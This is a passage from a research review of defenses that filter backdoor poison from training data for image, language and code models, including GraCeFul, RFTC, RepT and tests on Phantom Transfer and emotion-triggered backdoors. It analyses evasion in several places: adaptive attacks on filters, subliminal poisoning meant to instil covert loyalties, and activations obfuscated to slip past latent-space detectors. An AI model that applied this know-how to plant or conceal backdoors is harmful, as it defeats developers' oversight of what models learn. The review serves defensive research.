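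This check doesn't depend on latent separation, but it needs CLIP to classify the images accurately. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely above chance for ten digits, and the BPP attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the defense. An appendix proves that the split finds most of the poisoned images if most of them fall in the flagged ranges. Like the spectral lemma, the proof assumes the separation instead of deriving it, and Xu and colleagues note that adaptive poisoning could violate this assumption.

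Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, give the network an easier place to store the backdoor. Their defense needs no additional data, but the defender must control training and alter the network:

1. Add a small branch of a few convolutional layers that runs from the input straight to the classifier, in parallel with the main network.
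2. Train both together. The decoy branch tends to learn the trigger first, because a trigger is simpler than the content of a photograph.
3. Combine the two predictions, giving more weight to the branch that is less certain. This gives the main network a chance to learn clean examples that the decoy learned first.
4. Add terms to the training objective that push the two branches toward different features and different predictions for the same example. Otherwise the main network could learn the poison as well.
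5. Delete the decoy after training.

Early in training under five attacks, the decoy had a higher attack success rate than the main network and lower accuracy on clean images. After one pass over data poisoned with BadNets, most of the poisoned images clustered tightly in the decoy's representations but were scattered in the main network's, often near their true classes. If this pattern holds generally, the defense creates a separation in the decoy that doesn't have to exist in the main network.

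The defense assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut, which isn't true of every attack. Hou and colleagues found that networks learned all-to-all and untargeted backdoors more slowly than the ordinary task. Zhu and colleagues expect complex triggers to be a problem because the main network may learn a trigger that the decoy fails to capture early. They added terms that use each branch's features from the previous pass to keep the branches apart. Regularization samples also make the trigger a poorer shortcut, so combining them with a complex trigger would be a natural test of the defense.

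### Attackers who knew the new defense

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch were adapted to the filters of 2018 to 2021. For a defense published later, they are fixed attacks designed without knowledge of it. Good results against them are still useful evidence, because Qi and colleagues didn't tune them to one filter and many methods struggle with the weak separation they produce. But these results aren't evidence that the defense would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. SPECTRE also did well against existing attacks before it failed against the first ones designed to suppress the separation it needed.

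Hou and colleagues describe Adaptive-Patch as a worst case for FLARE, but they didn't design an attack specifically to evade FLARE. In their other robustness test, they lowered the poison rate of five ordinary attacks to as little as 2% of the dataset, or 1,000 images, and FLARE still found nearly all the poisoned images. An attacker who knows that FLARE looks for a compact, stable cluster would use fewer images or many different triggers. FLARE found none of the 20 poisoned images in the Checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10.

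Mo and colleagues also built new attacks by combining three existing tricks: regularization samples, weakened training triggers, and a trigger whose target class depends on the image's original class or on the trigger's strength. In its weakest result on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST appears to have caught about 80% of the triggered images. These combinations make the poison more varied, but none of them uses TED-LaST's score. An attacker could use it by training a substitute model, computing the ranks at each layer, and applying the trigger only to images that already lie close to the target class in the early layers.

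The attackers in the CLIP-guided tests knew the most. Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker can see the whole training set and knows the defense in full, but can't control training. One attack hid random parts of a clean-label trigger and made it fainter, as in Adaptive-Blend. Its success rate was 95.9% without the defense and 2.4% with it. Another attack blended pictures from two classes and labeled the result as a third to try to confuse CLIP. The defense reduced its success rate from 85.0% to 0.3%.

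Neither attack seems to exploit this knowledge fully. The clean-label attack used Adaptive-Blend's weakened and varied triggers but not its regularization samples, which had contributed most to evading the older filters. For the blended pictures, CLIP divided its probability between the two classes shown, but nothing in the pictures suggested the third class, which was the attacker's label, so that label still looked wrong. Since CLIP is public, an attacker could run it on candidate images and poison only those for which it already gives the target label a fairly high probability. Such images might be scarce, but many backdoors need only a few hundred.

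The main threat model for the decoy defense is more restrictive. The attacker may alter the data in any way but doesn't know the network's architecture or training objective. Zhu and colleagues also consider adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense exists. That knowledge is much less useful to an attacker than being able to train a copy of the defended network and try out triggers on it. A demanding test would let the attacker do this while still controlling only the data.

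Yang and colleagues also evaluated an attack designed for SCR, separately from the twelve in their main comparison. SCR assumes a single target class and a shift that the poisoned examples share, so a demanding attack might violate both assumptions. An attacker could aim different triggers at many classes, which would raise the median that SCR compares each class against. Having many target classes weakens SCAn in a similar way. Within a class, several triggers could shift the representations in different directions, so that no single u describes them all. Each trigger would need enough examples to work, and the attacker would have to find out whether that much poison makes the attack detectable. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

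## Language and code models: tests on poison with a shared trigger or response

Most of the filters tested on images compare examples with the same class label. Chat-model training data consists of prompts and free-text responses without class labels, so the defender must choose which examples to compare and which of the model's internal values to use.

### What changes when the output is text

The simplest option is to treat the whole dataset as one class, which usually makes the poison fraction much smaller. The clean examples also vary more, since translations, summaries and trivia answers probably differ from one another far more than photographs of birds do. The most prominent division in the data may well be between tasks.

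Choosing a representation is harder for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier produces one late-layer vector per image, whereas a language model produces a vector for every token at every layer. The defender could use the vector for the last token of the prompt, the vector for the first token of the response, an average over all tokens, or a gradient, and each might reveal different poison.

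Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, show how groups of clean examples can mislead a filter. They tested CUBE, an earlier method that trains the model on the suspect data for one pass, clusters the last hidden states and deletes the outliers, on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. CUBE found every poisoned example but, judging from the published scores, also deleted between about 10% and 66% of the clean ones. On WebQA, the smallest dataset, the model's accuracy fell from about 47% to about 38%.

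In these tests, the hidden states separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones. But the clean examples also formed clusters, and CUBE had no reliable way to distinguish these harmless clusters from the poisoned ones.

### GraCeFul: clustering gradients

Wu and colleagues propose a filter called GraCeFul, which clusters gradients instead. An example's gradient describes how the model's weights would change if the model trained on that example. The defender computes it before fine-tuning on the suspect data:

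1. Pass one example through the model and compute the gradient for the output layer, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which breaks the gradient into coarse and fine patterns, much as JPEG compression does with a picture. Keep the coarsest 1/64 of the result.
3. Compress the remainder to 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
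4. Divide all the examples into two clusters by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups.
5. Delete the smaller cluster, on the assumption that the attacker poisoned only a minority of the data.

The gradient for the output matrix W has a simple form, apart from a constant factor:

∇W = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

Here hₜ is the last hidden state at position t, and pₜ contains the model's probabilities for the next token. The vector yₜ has a 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. Each gradient combines latent representations with prediction errors. Two examples have similar gradients if the model makes similar errors on the same words in similar contexts.

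The poison in these tests made such errors very likely. The three attacks had different triggers: four rare words, the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", and a pair of words placed in separate parts of the prompt. But all three added the same instruction to click on a malicious link after the correct answer. This text was longer than a typical correct answer, which averaged about five tokens. A model that had not yet trained on the poison would therefore make large errors on the same words in every poisoned example.

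GraCeFul therefore probably relies more on the repeated response than on the trigger. The usual reasons for expecting latent separation hardly apply, because the model has not yet learned to associate the trigger with anything. Appending the same text to examples without a trigger would show how much the trigger contributes.

On the three datasets with 5,000 examples each, GraCeFul found between 98.4% and 100% of the poisoned examples. On WebQA, which had 3,401 examples, it found between 87.4% and 89.1%. The published scores imply that it deleted almost no clean examples. The attack success rate after training was zero in every case, even though about 43 of the 340 poisoned examples remained in one WebQA test. Results with another model, Vicuna-7B, were similar.

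Wu and colleagues attribute the separation to differences in how models learn backdoors and ordinary tasks in frequency space, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of the transform. A standard discrete cosine transform only changes the coordinates and preserves the distances between gradients, so any benefit has to come from discarding 63/64 of the coefficients. The order of the gradient's rows and columns is also largely arbitrary, so it's unclear what a coarse pattern across them would mean. The ablation tests varied the layer and the clustering algorithm but kept the transform. Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer. With gradients from the first attention layer, the attacks still succeeded between 60% and 99% of the time.

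### RFTC: clustering the words of the responses

If repeated responses give the poison away, a defender may not need the model's internals at all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, propose a filter called RFTC that examines only text. It needs a second, usually much smaller model that can do the same task:

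1. Ask this reference model to respond to each prompt in the dataset.
2. Split the dataset's own response into sentences. For each sentence, compute the share of its two-word sequences that also occur in the reference response, and mark the example as suspicious if any sentence scores below 10%.
3. Turn each suspicious response into a vector of word weights that are higher for words that are rare in the other responses.
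4. Cluster these vectors with k-means, using up to ten clusters.
5. Keep the loosest cluster, whose members differ most from one another, and delete the rest.

The first two steps remove most of the clean data before clustering. The last step assumes that poisoned responses share an unusual sentence and therefore form tight groups, while ordinary responses vary. In a published example, the shared sentence is "Get out of my way!", added to the end of otherwise normal translations.

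Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese–English translation datasets and on CoQA, a question-answering dataset that Wu and colleagues also used. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the data and trained Llama-2-7B on the examples the filter kept. For comparison, they ran GraCeFul on CoQA and on samples of 10,000 translation pairs. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Trigger | GraCeFul: poison removed | GraCeFul: clean data removed | GraCeFul: attack success after training | RFTC: poison removed |
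|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 | Rare word | 49.3 | 2.3 | 78.8 | 98.0 |
| IWSLT2017 | Pair of interjections | 34.0 | 4.0 | 87.4 | 98.1 |
| IWSLT2017 | Sentence structure | 97.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 97.6 |
| WMT18 | Rare word | 83.8 | 4.3 | 61.6 | 99.7 |
| WMT18 | Pair of interjections | 100.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| WMT18 | Sentence structure | 99.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| CoQA | Rare word | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
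| CoQA | Pair of interjections | 66.7 | 21.1 | 42.4 | 95.9 |
| CoQA | Sentence structure | 100.0 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 98.2 |

RFTC removed no clean examples, to the published precision, and reduced attack success to zero in all nine tests. GraCeFul was far less reliable than in its original tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to noise and its assumption of a single trigger. The second explanation fits the results fairly well, since GraCeFul always caught the attack that used one sentence structure, while the other two attacks used three different words or pairs. The lower poison fraction may also matter, because GraCeFul always makes two clusters, and when poison is rare, they are more likely to separate two kinds of clean example.

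RFTC's performance also varied more than the table shows. In a separate test on translation pairs with 1% poison, it found only 65.4% of the poisoned examples that used a rare word as the trigger. Clustering without the reference-model comparison flagged between 23% and 44% of the clean examples at 1% poison. When the data contained no poison, RFTC still deleted 4.7% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.4% of CoQA.

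RFTC's comparison with a reference model works best when a prompt has only a few good answers. Two good replies to a request for a poem may share hardly any two-word sequences, so RFTC would mark nearly all such replies as suspicious. RFTC's success shows that a repeated sentence is easy to find in the text of the responses. It isn't evidence that latent representations separate poison from clean data, because RFTC doesn't use them.

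Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, search for repeated content in a trained model's output. In the attack they study, the attacker uses no trigger phrase but picks a task, such as writing short verses, and makes the responses to it mention a certain name, a certain sentence or members of a certain category. The auditor compares the fine-tuned model with its original on 141 candidate tasks and selects the three on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most. The auditor then looks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never occur in the original's. Sun and colleagues also tried using differences in attention activations or hidden states to locate the poisoned task, but these worked no better than output probabilities.

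### Starting from a known bad response

A defender who has already seen the backdoor in action can search for training examples that resemble it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called RepT. It starts with a prompt and the model's bad response. For this pair and every training example, the defender records the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. The hidden state summarizes the prompt, and the gradient indicates how the model's internal state would have to change for it to begin that response. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity to the bad case.

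In the backdoor test, Li and colleagues took 5,000 instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and poisoned 5% of them by adding the prefix "TY" and changing the sentiment of the response. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time in each. On average, between 99.7% and 99.9% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. The figure was between 4% and 8% for six earlier attribution methods, which compare gradients of the model's weights, and would be 5% for random guessing.

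Unlike RFTC, RepT relies on latent representations, so this is good evidence that poisoned examples resembled a triggered prompt inside these models. But the defender starts with the trigger and the response it produces. A filter has neither, so it would first have to identify "TY" as the property to compare. The ranking also doesn't provide a cutoff for deletion, although a person could read down the list until the examples looked normal.

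RepT can also trace problems that have no trigger, which makes it useful for investigating what went wrong after the fact. When 250 of 5,000 training examples contained harmful answers, between 96.6% and 99.2% of the 250 examples it ranked highest were harmful. In tests with 100 false statements among 1,000 examples, such as giving "Na" as the symbol for silver, between 88% and 98% of the top 100 were false. In further tests, RepT did worse when it pooled all the tokens than when it used only the last prompt token and the first response token.

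### Whether different triggers share a representation

If all backdoors looked somewhat alike inside a model, a defender might be able to find one without a known example of it. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that already contained one. In one case, the attacker's trigger "Current year: 2024" made a sentiment classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answers with "Aha". The researchers then added two triggers that produced a different phrase. In t-SNE plots of the last input token, prompts with the three triggers formed complicated patterns in a middle layer, but in the last layer they were close together and away from normal prompts.

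Lin and colleagues argue that this happens because training on the new triggers partly overwrites the attacker's response, so all three triggers produce the same answer and the model represents them similarly just before giving it. They strengthened the effect by adding a term to the training objective that makes the model represent their own two triggers more similarly. Their defense then retrains the model to answer normally when it sees the known triggers. For backdoors planted by fine-tuning, this lowered average attack success from 95–99% to 2.9–5.9%.

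The defender therefore helps to create the convergence. The convergence is evidence that a model can handle unrelated triggers in similar ways, but not that different backdoors were alike before the defender intervened.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for similarities between backdoors without planting new triggers. It compares the activations of backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B with those of the clean original on the same triggered prompts. To do this, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of three backdoors, it lists the ten features that changed most. Of about 65,000 features, five were on at least two lists. This is far more overlap than chance would produce, but features that change in almost any fine-tuned model would also appear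 on more than one list.

Interventions on the five features suggest that different backdoors partly share a mechanism. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of an unseen backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment by 96%, while suppressing the other four had almost no effect. When the attacker planted a similar backdoor by editing the model's weights, suppressing the same feature reduced the backdoor's success by only 42%.

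The detector built from such features had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models (0.5 is chance), which is much too low for finding rare poison. Suppressing the shared features during fine-tuning looks more promising because the defender doesn't have to identify any poisoned examples. It cut the success rate of one backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%, but it hasn't been tested against an attacker who knows which features it suppresses.

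### Preference data

The tests of GraCeFul, RFTC and RepT used supervised examples, in which each prompt has one response to imitate. Developers also train chat models on preference data, where each prompt comes with two responses and a label for the better one. They use these labels to train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning. An attacker can add a trigger to some prompts and swap their labels, so that the reward model scores the worse response higher whenever the trigger is present.

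Lin and colleagues include backdoors of this kind in their experiments, but their defense repairs a finished model and doesn't identify the poisoned preference pairs. Results from supervised data may not apply to finding those pairs. Swapping a label adds no new text to either response, so RFTC would have no repeated sentence to find. The designer of a representation-based filter would have to choose whether to compare the prompts, the responses or the difference between the two responses.

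### Spectral Signatures on code models

Much of the training data for language models that summarize and complete code comes from public repositories. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested the filter of Tran and colleagues on models that summarize Python functions. Every poisoned function had the same false summary, "This function is load from the disk safely." A fixed trigger gave every poisoned function the same dead code, which has no effect when the program runs. A grammatical trigger generated different dead code each time, and an adaptive trigger renamed variables to suit each function. Without a defense, all three attacks always succeeded, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

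Researchers who apply the filter to code usually score examples along the ten directions of greatest variation instead of only the first. Le and colleagues compared this setting with 27 others that differed in the number of directions, the share of data deleted and the model that supplied the representations. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after filtering and retraining.

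| Trigger | Poison fraction | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3 | 28.1 |
| Fixed | 10% | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0 | 13.7 |

The usual setting failed almost completely against the two simpler triggers at 5% and 10%, although the poisoned examples shared a trigger type and had the same response. The researchers found better settings by measuring attack success after retraining, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. No single setting was best for every attack.

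Surprisingly, the filter did better with less poison, probably partly because it deleted more data relative to the amount of poison. The compared settings delete 10% or 15% of the dataset, which is 10 to 15 times the amount of poison when the poison fraction is 1%, but only 1 to 1.5 times when it is 10%.

The number of directions also mattered at 1% poison, where settings with at least ten directions left an average attack success of 10.8% and settings with three or fewer left 97.8%. This would be expected if rare poison adds too little variance to appear among the first few directions. Le and colleagues report the opposite pattern at 5% and 10% poison, but those averages differ by only 6.4 and 1.5 percentage points, well within their margins of error.

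In the code experiments, too, the share of poison removed was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived. Judging from the purity of the remaining data, the filter with the best settings at 5% must have removed about 97% of the fixed-trigger poison and 94% of the adaptive poison. Yet the fixed trigger still worked 28.1% of the time, while the adaptive one never did. Across all the settings, the purity of the remaining data predicted attack success much better than the share of poison removed did. Both measures require labels showing which examples are poisoned.

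A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model, with 1% poison. After filtering, less than 0.1% of the remaining examples were poisoned, so the filter had removed more than 90% of the poison. The fixed trigger still succeeded 100% of the time, and the grammatical trigger succeeded 50% or 100% of the time, depending on the setting. These success rates are rough, since every rate in this test is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests that the researchers measured it on very few triggered functions. If the rates are approximately right, the attack can work on a newer model even when very little poison remains.

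### A constant number of poisoned examples in a growing dataset

The strongest evidence that a small number of poisoned documents is enough comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained language models from scratch in addition to running fine-tuning tests. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker who knows this has no reason to add more poison when the dataset grows.

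A fixed amount of poison in a growing dataset is a serious problem for a spectral filter, because the gap that the spectral lemma requires, σ√(6/ε), grows as the poisoned fraction ε shrinks. With 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, ε is 0.25% and the required gap is about 49σ. With the same 250 among 1,000,000, the required gap is about 155σ.

A filter may well succeed with a smaller gap. If the defender knew the direction of the poison, two round Gaussian groups would need to be only about 5.8σ apart in the first case and 7.1σ in the second. Finding that direction is harder. With d equally variable dimensions and n examples, random matrix theory implies that the direction of greatest variation starts to point toward p poisoned examples only when the gap exceeds roughly σ(dn)^(1/4)/√p. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions per token, so this threshold is about 9σ for 100,000 examples and 16σ for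 1,000,000.

Sorting the data by task would help if the attacker had poisoned only one task. Suppose the 100,000 examples are split equally among 20 tasks. If all 250 poisoned examples belong to one task, they make up 5% of it, and the distance the lemma requires falls from 49σ to 11σ. If the attacker spreads them evenly, each task has 12 or 13 poisoned examples, so the poison fraction is still 0.25% and the required distance is still 49σ.

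A dataset with 250 poisoned examples in 1,000,000 is 0.025% poison, far less than in the published filter tests. GraCeFul's original tests used 10%, RepT used 5%, and RFTC and the code experiments used at least 1%. RFTC's comparison with a reference model would raise the poison fraction, since it set aside about 85% of the clean translation pairs as unsuspicious. At that rate, though, poison would still make up only about 0.17% of the examples left to cluster.

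## Language models: tests on poison designed to survive filtering

GraCeFul and RFTC did well mainly on poison that repeated the same sentence in its responses, which an attacker who expects a filter would probably avoid. Two studies from 2026 tested poison with far fewer signs for a filter to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, no example visibly expresses the behavior it teaches. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, the trigger is an emotional tone instead of a fixed phrase. Most defenses failed in both studies, but only some failures are evidence about latent separability.

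### Subliminal learning

Phantom Transfer builds on an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning*. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, a language model called the teacher is told to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, then writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trains only on this output. The output never mentions cats, but the student sometimes starts naming them as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It almost disappeared when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, which suggests that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights.

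This is a problem for any filter that looks for a distinct group of examples. Suppose half of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, and the poison shifts their representations by 0.3 standard deviations along one direction. Even a defender who knew that direction and deleted the 10% of examples farthest along it would remove only about 13% of the poisoned examples, along with 7% of the clean ones. A defender who didn't know the direction would have trouble finding it, because the shift raises the variance along it by about 2%.

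However, the averages of the two halves would differ by about 15 standard errors. Training also accumulates small differences that many examples share, so a student might learn a trait that is barely detectable in any one example. In that case, a defender could tell a poisoned dataset from a clean one but not know which examples to delete.

### The attack and its targets

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who fine-tunes a model on instructions and short answers to make it more concise. An attacker poisons the dataset so that the model becomes more concise but also develops a fondness for a target the attacker chose. The developer can filter or rewrite the data before training and audit the model afterward. The worry behind this threat model is secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances someone's interests.

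The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The experiments used about 52,000 prompts from the public Alpaca dataset. The students were two open-weight models, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini. To measure attack success, the researchers asked each trained model 50 questions such as "Name your favorite country" and counted how often it named the target.

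The published results imply an average success rate of 51% with data written by Gemma-3 and 37% with data written by GPT-4.1. Models trained on clean data named the target 0.25% of the time. Unlike the original subliminal learning effect, this one often passed between different model families.

### Eleven defenses

Draganov and colleagues count 11 data-level defenses, although one is a control that removes 10% of the examples at random. Five of the others work on the text:

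- Two filters look for words that are unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. The stronger version uses a clean counterpart of the poisoned dataset as its reference.
- Two filters use GPT-5.1-mini as a judge of each example. The stronger version gives the judge the target and a full description of the attack.
- The paraphrasing defense uses GPT-5.1-mini to rewrite every answer in the dataset.

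Four defenses use representations: Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest, which is a general outlier detector. Another defense is a classifier trained on labeled examples of the poison.

The table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers that named the target after the model was trained on the data from Gemma-3 that remained after each defense. "Informed" marks the stronger versions of the defenses.

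| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 76 | 65 | 46 |
| Random removal | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, informed | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Judge | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Judge, informed | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrasing | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Activation Clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
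| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Spectral Signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Poison classifier | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from a single training run. Random removal alone lowered the rate for the UK by 10 percentage points and, in OLMo-2, raised the rate for Stalin from 2% to 35%.

Paraphrasing was the most effective of the defenses tested on all four models. The attack's average success rate was 36% after paraphrasing, compared with 56% after random removal. Draganov and colleagues call the reduction marginal, but it is about a third. Still, a preference that survives when every answer is rewritten can't depend entirely on exact wording.

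The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The basic word-frequency filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of them, only slightly more than the 3.6% of clean examples it flagged. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples but 7.8% of the clean ones. Both caught every poisoned example in a dataset with more obvious poison, which used a fixed trigger word.

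### What the representation filters could have found

A text filter's failure doesn't refute latent separability, because two examples can look equally harmless as text and still have different representations. The relevant tests are of Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest. These tests provide little evidence about the assumption, for two reasons.

The representations came from all-MPNet-v2, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors and never trained on the poison. The usual arguments for separation concern what a network learns by training on the poison, so they don't directly apply to this encoder.

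The other reason is that every example in the datasets was poisoned unless stated otherwise, and Draganov and colleagues state no exception for these tests. A filter can't separate a poisoned group from a clean one when there is no clean group. In the spectral calculation, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance, which is zero when ε = 1. Any data that remains after filtering is also entirely poisoned.

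The results show that these filters don't protect a developer who obtains an entirely poisoned dataset, but not whether poisoned and clean examples would overlap inside a model trained on a mixture of both.

The poison classifier gives better evidence about individual examples, because its designers trained it on labeled data. It was a version of Gemma-3-4B that sorted examples into five classes, one clean and one for each target. It classified 40% of new examples correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing, so individual examples carried a weak signal. It recognized the pro-Stalin data best, and that was the only target for which its filtering stopped the attack. However, the test was harder than one with mixed data, where removing part of the poison would also lower the poison fraction.

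### Conditions and limits of the attack

The success of Phantom Transfer depended on the fraction of training examples that were poisoned rather than their number. In tests on Gemma-3 with Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with fixed triggers. An attacker who contributes a tiny share of a large dataset is therefore a much smaller threat with Phantom Transfer than with a fixed-trigger backdoor. Mixing in clean data weakens the attack, but Draganov and colleagues point out that the developer needs enough trusted data to do this.

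The attack's success also depended on how open-ended the prompts were. With 5,000 poisoned examples built on open-ended prompts, the model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for prompts of medium openness. Results also varied unpredictably between targets. The pro-Stalin data from GPT-4.1 had almost no effect on any student. In additional tests, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time after training on the pro-Reagan data, while Gemma-4-12B did so 6% of the time.

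Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan makes the model favor Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned. Phrases about Reagan made the model favor Catholicism most often, followed by phrases about the United States and then unrelated phrases. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much worse. The half-poisoned data would have been a more suitable test for representation-based filters than the fully poisoned data, although most of those filters assume that poisoned examples are a minority.

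Nobody has identified which features of the text carry the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subject during pretraining, which would explain why the effect transfers between model families and survives paraphrasing. They tested only supervised fine-tuning with short answers and did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

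The fine-tuning method may also matter. The open-weight students used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to this method. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results can't show whether Phantom Transfer also depends on LoRA.

### Emotional style as a trigger

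In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a more conventional backdoor whose trigger is a certain emotional style, such as anger or humility. The model gives the attacker's response when a prompt has that style and behaves normally when the same request is neutral. With about 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 98.25% of the time across four main models and three datasets. Removing the emotion while keeping the request reduced success to zero.

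Most of the defenses hardly lowered the attack's success rate. ONION, which removes words that make a text improbable, left it at 97% or higher, as one would expect when no single word carries the trigger. SANDE, which tries to remove a backdoor from the trained model, left it at 99.45%. Further training on clean instructions lowered it to 94.1% in Llama 2 and 90.4% in Vicuna.

CleanGen was the exception. It compares the suspect model's word probabilities with those of a trusted clean model during generation, and replaces suspicious words. This reduced attack success to zero for the emotional trigger and two other attacks, with almost no change in performance on ordinary prompts. But the defender needs a clean model suited to the same task, and a defender who has one may not need the suspect model.

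CUBE is the only one of these defenses that clusters training examples by their hidden states. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, it flagged none of the 55 poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues say that the emotional examples overlap heavily with clean ones, but their t-SNE plots show emotional prompts separated from neutral ones in several layers of Llama 2. t-SNE can exaggerate such gaps, but the plots make it doubtful that overlap explains the failure.

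CUBE also flagged none of the poison in three of the four other attacks, including one that began every poisoned prompt with "Current year: 2024", and caught 16% in the fourth. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it had caught every poisoned example when 10% of the data was poisoned. The poison was rarer here, so the clustering may have followed other differences between questions. The reported AUC of 49.99% doesn't show whether this happened, because it is the average of the share of poison caught (0%) and the share of clean data kept (99.98%). Ranking the examples might have revealed a difference that CUBE's yes-or-no decision missed.

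Although the trigger varied, the attacker's response to general instructions was always the same sentence about humanity and artificial intelligence. Liu and colleagues didn't test RFTC, which is designed to detect this kind of repetition.

### Few tests with informed attackers

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker who controls training can give a language model a backdoor whose triggered inputs evade latent-space detectors. An attacker who could only poison the data was sometimes able to evade these detectors too, but doing so made the backdoor less reliable.

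In both cases the detectors checked inputs to a finished model, so neither result tests a filter for fine-tuning data. There is very little evidence on how those filters handle poison designed to survive them. The experiments with GraCeFul, RFTC and Spectral Signatures on code all used fixed attacks. The "adaptive" trigger in the code experiments was adapted to each function, not to the filter. The emotional trigger makes fixed patterns harder to find, but Liu and colleagues did not adjust it to CUBE.

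In *Phantom Transfer*, the defender usually had information about the attacker, rather than the reverse. Draganov and colleagues did design the poison to look harmless to the kind of model used as a judge, so the judge's test comes closest to one against an informed attacker, but a judge examines text, not representations. None of these studies therefore tests a representation-based filter for fine-tuning data against an attacker who controls only the data and designed the poison to defeat that filter. Image filters were tested against such attackers years ago.

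A fair test would give the attacker a copy of the filter and enough computing power to train similar models, but no control over the developer's training. The attacker could then vary the triggers, the responses and the amount of poison, and include triggered prompts with normal answers. Those examples would be the closest equivalent to the regularization samples that helped hide poisoned images.

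The test data should be a realistic mixture of tasks in which most examples are clean. The filter should use representations from a model trained on that mixture, unless it was designed to work before training, as GraCeFul was. The filter's designers should choose the layer, the number of clusters and the share of examples to delete without looking at the poison labels. They would then need to retrain the model several times and compare attack success with what it is after deleting the same number of examples at random. For Phantom Transfer, the test should also include the lowest poison fraction at which the attack still works, since a filter that is useless when 100% of the examples are poisoned might help when 20% are.

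### Audits and white-box methods

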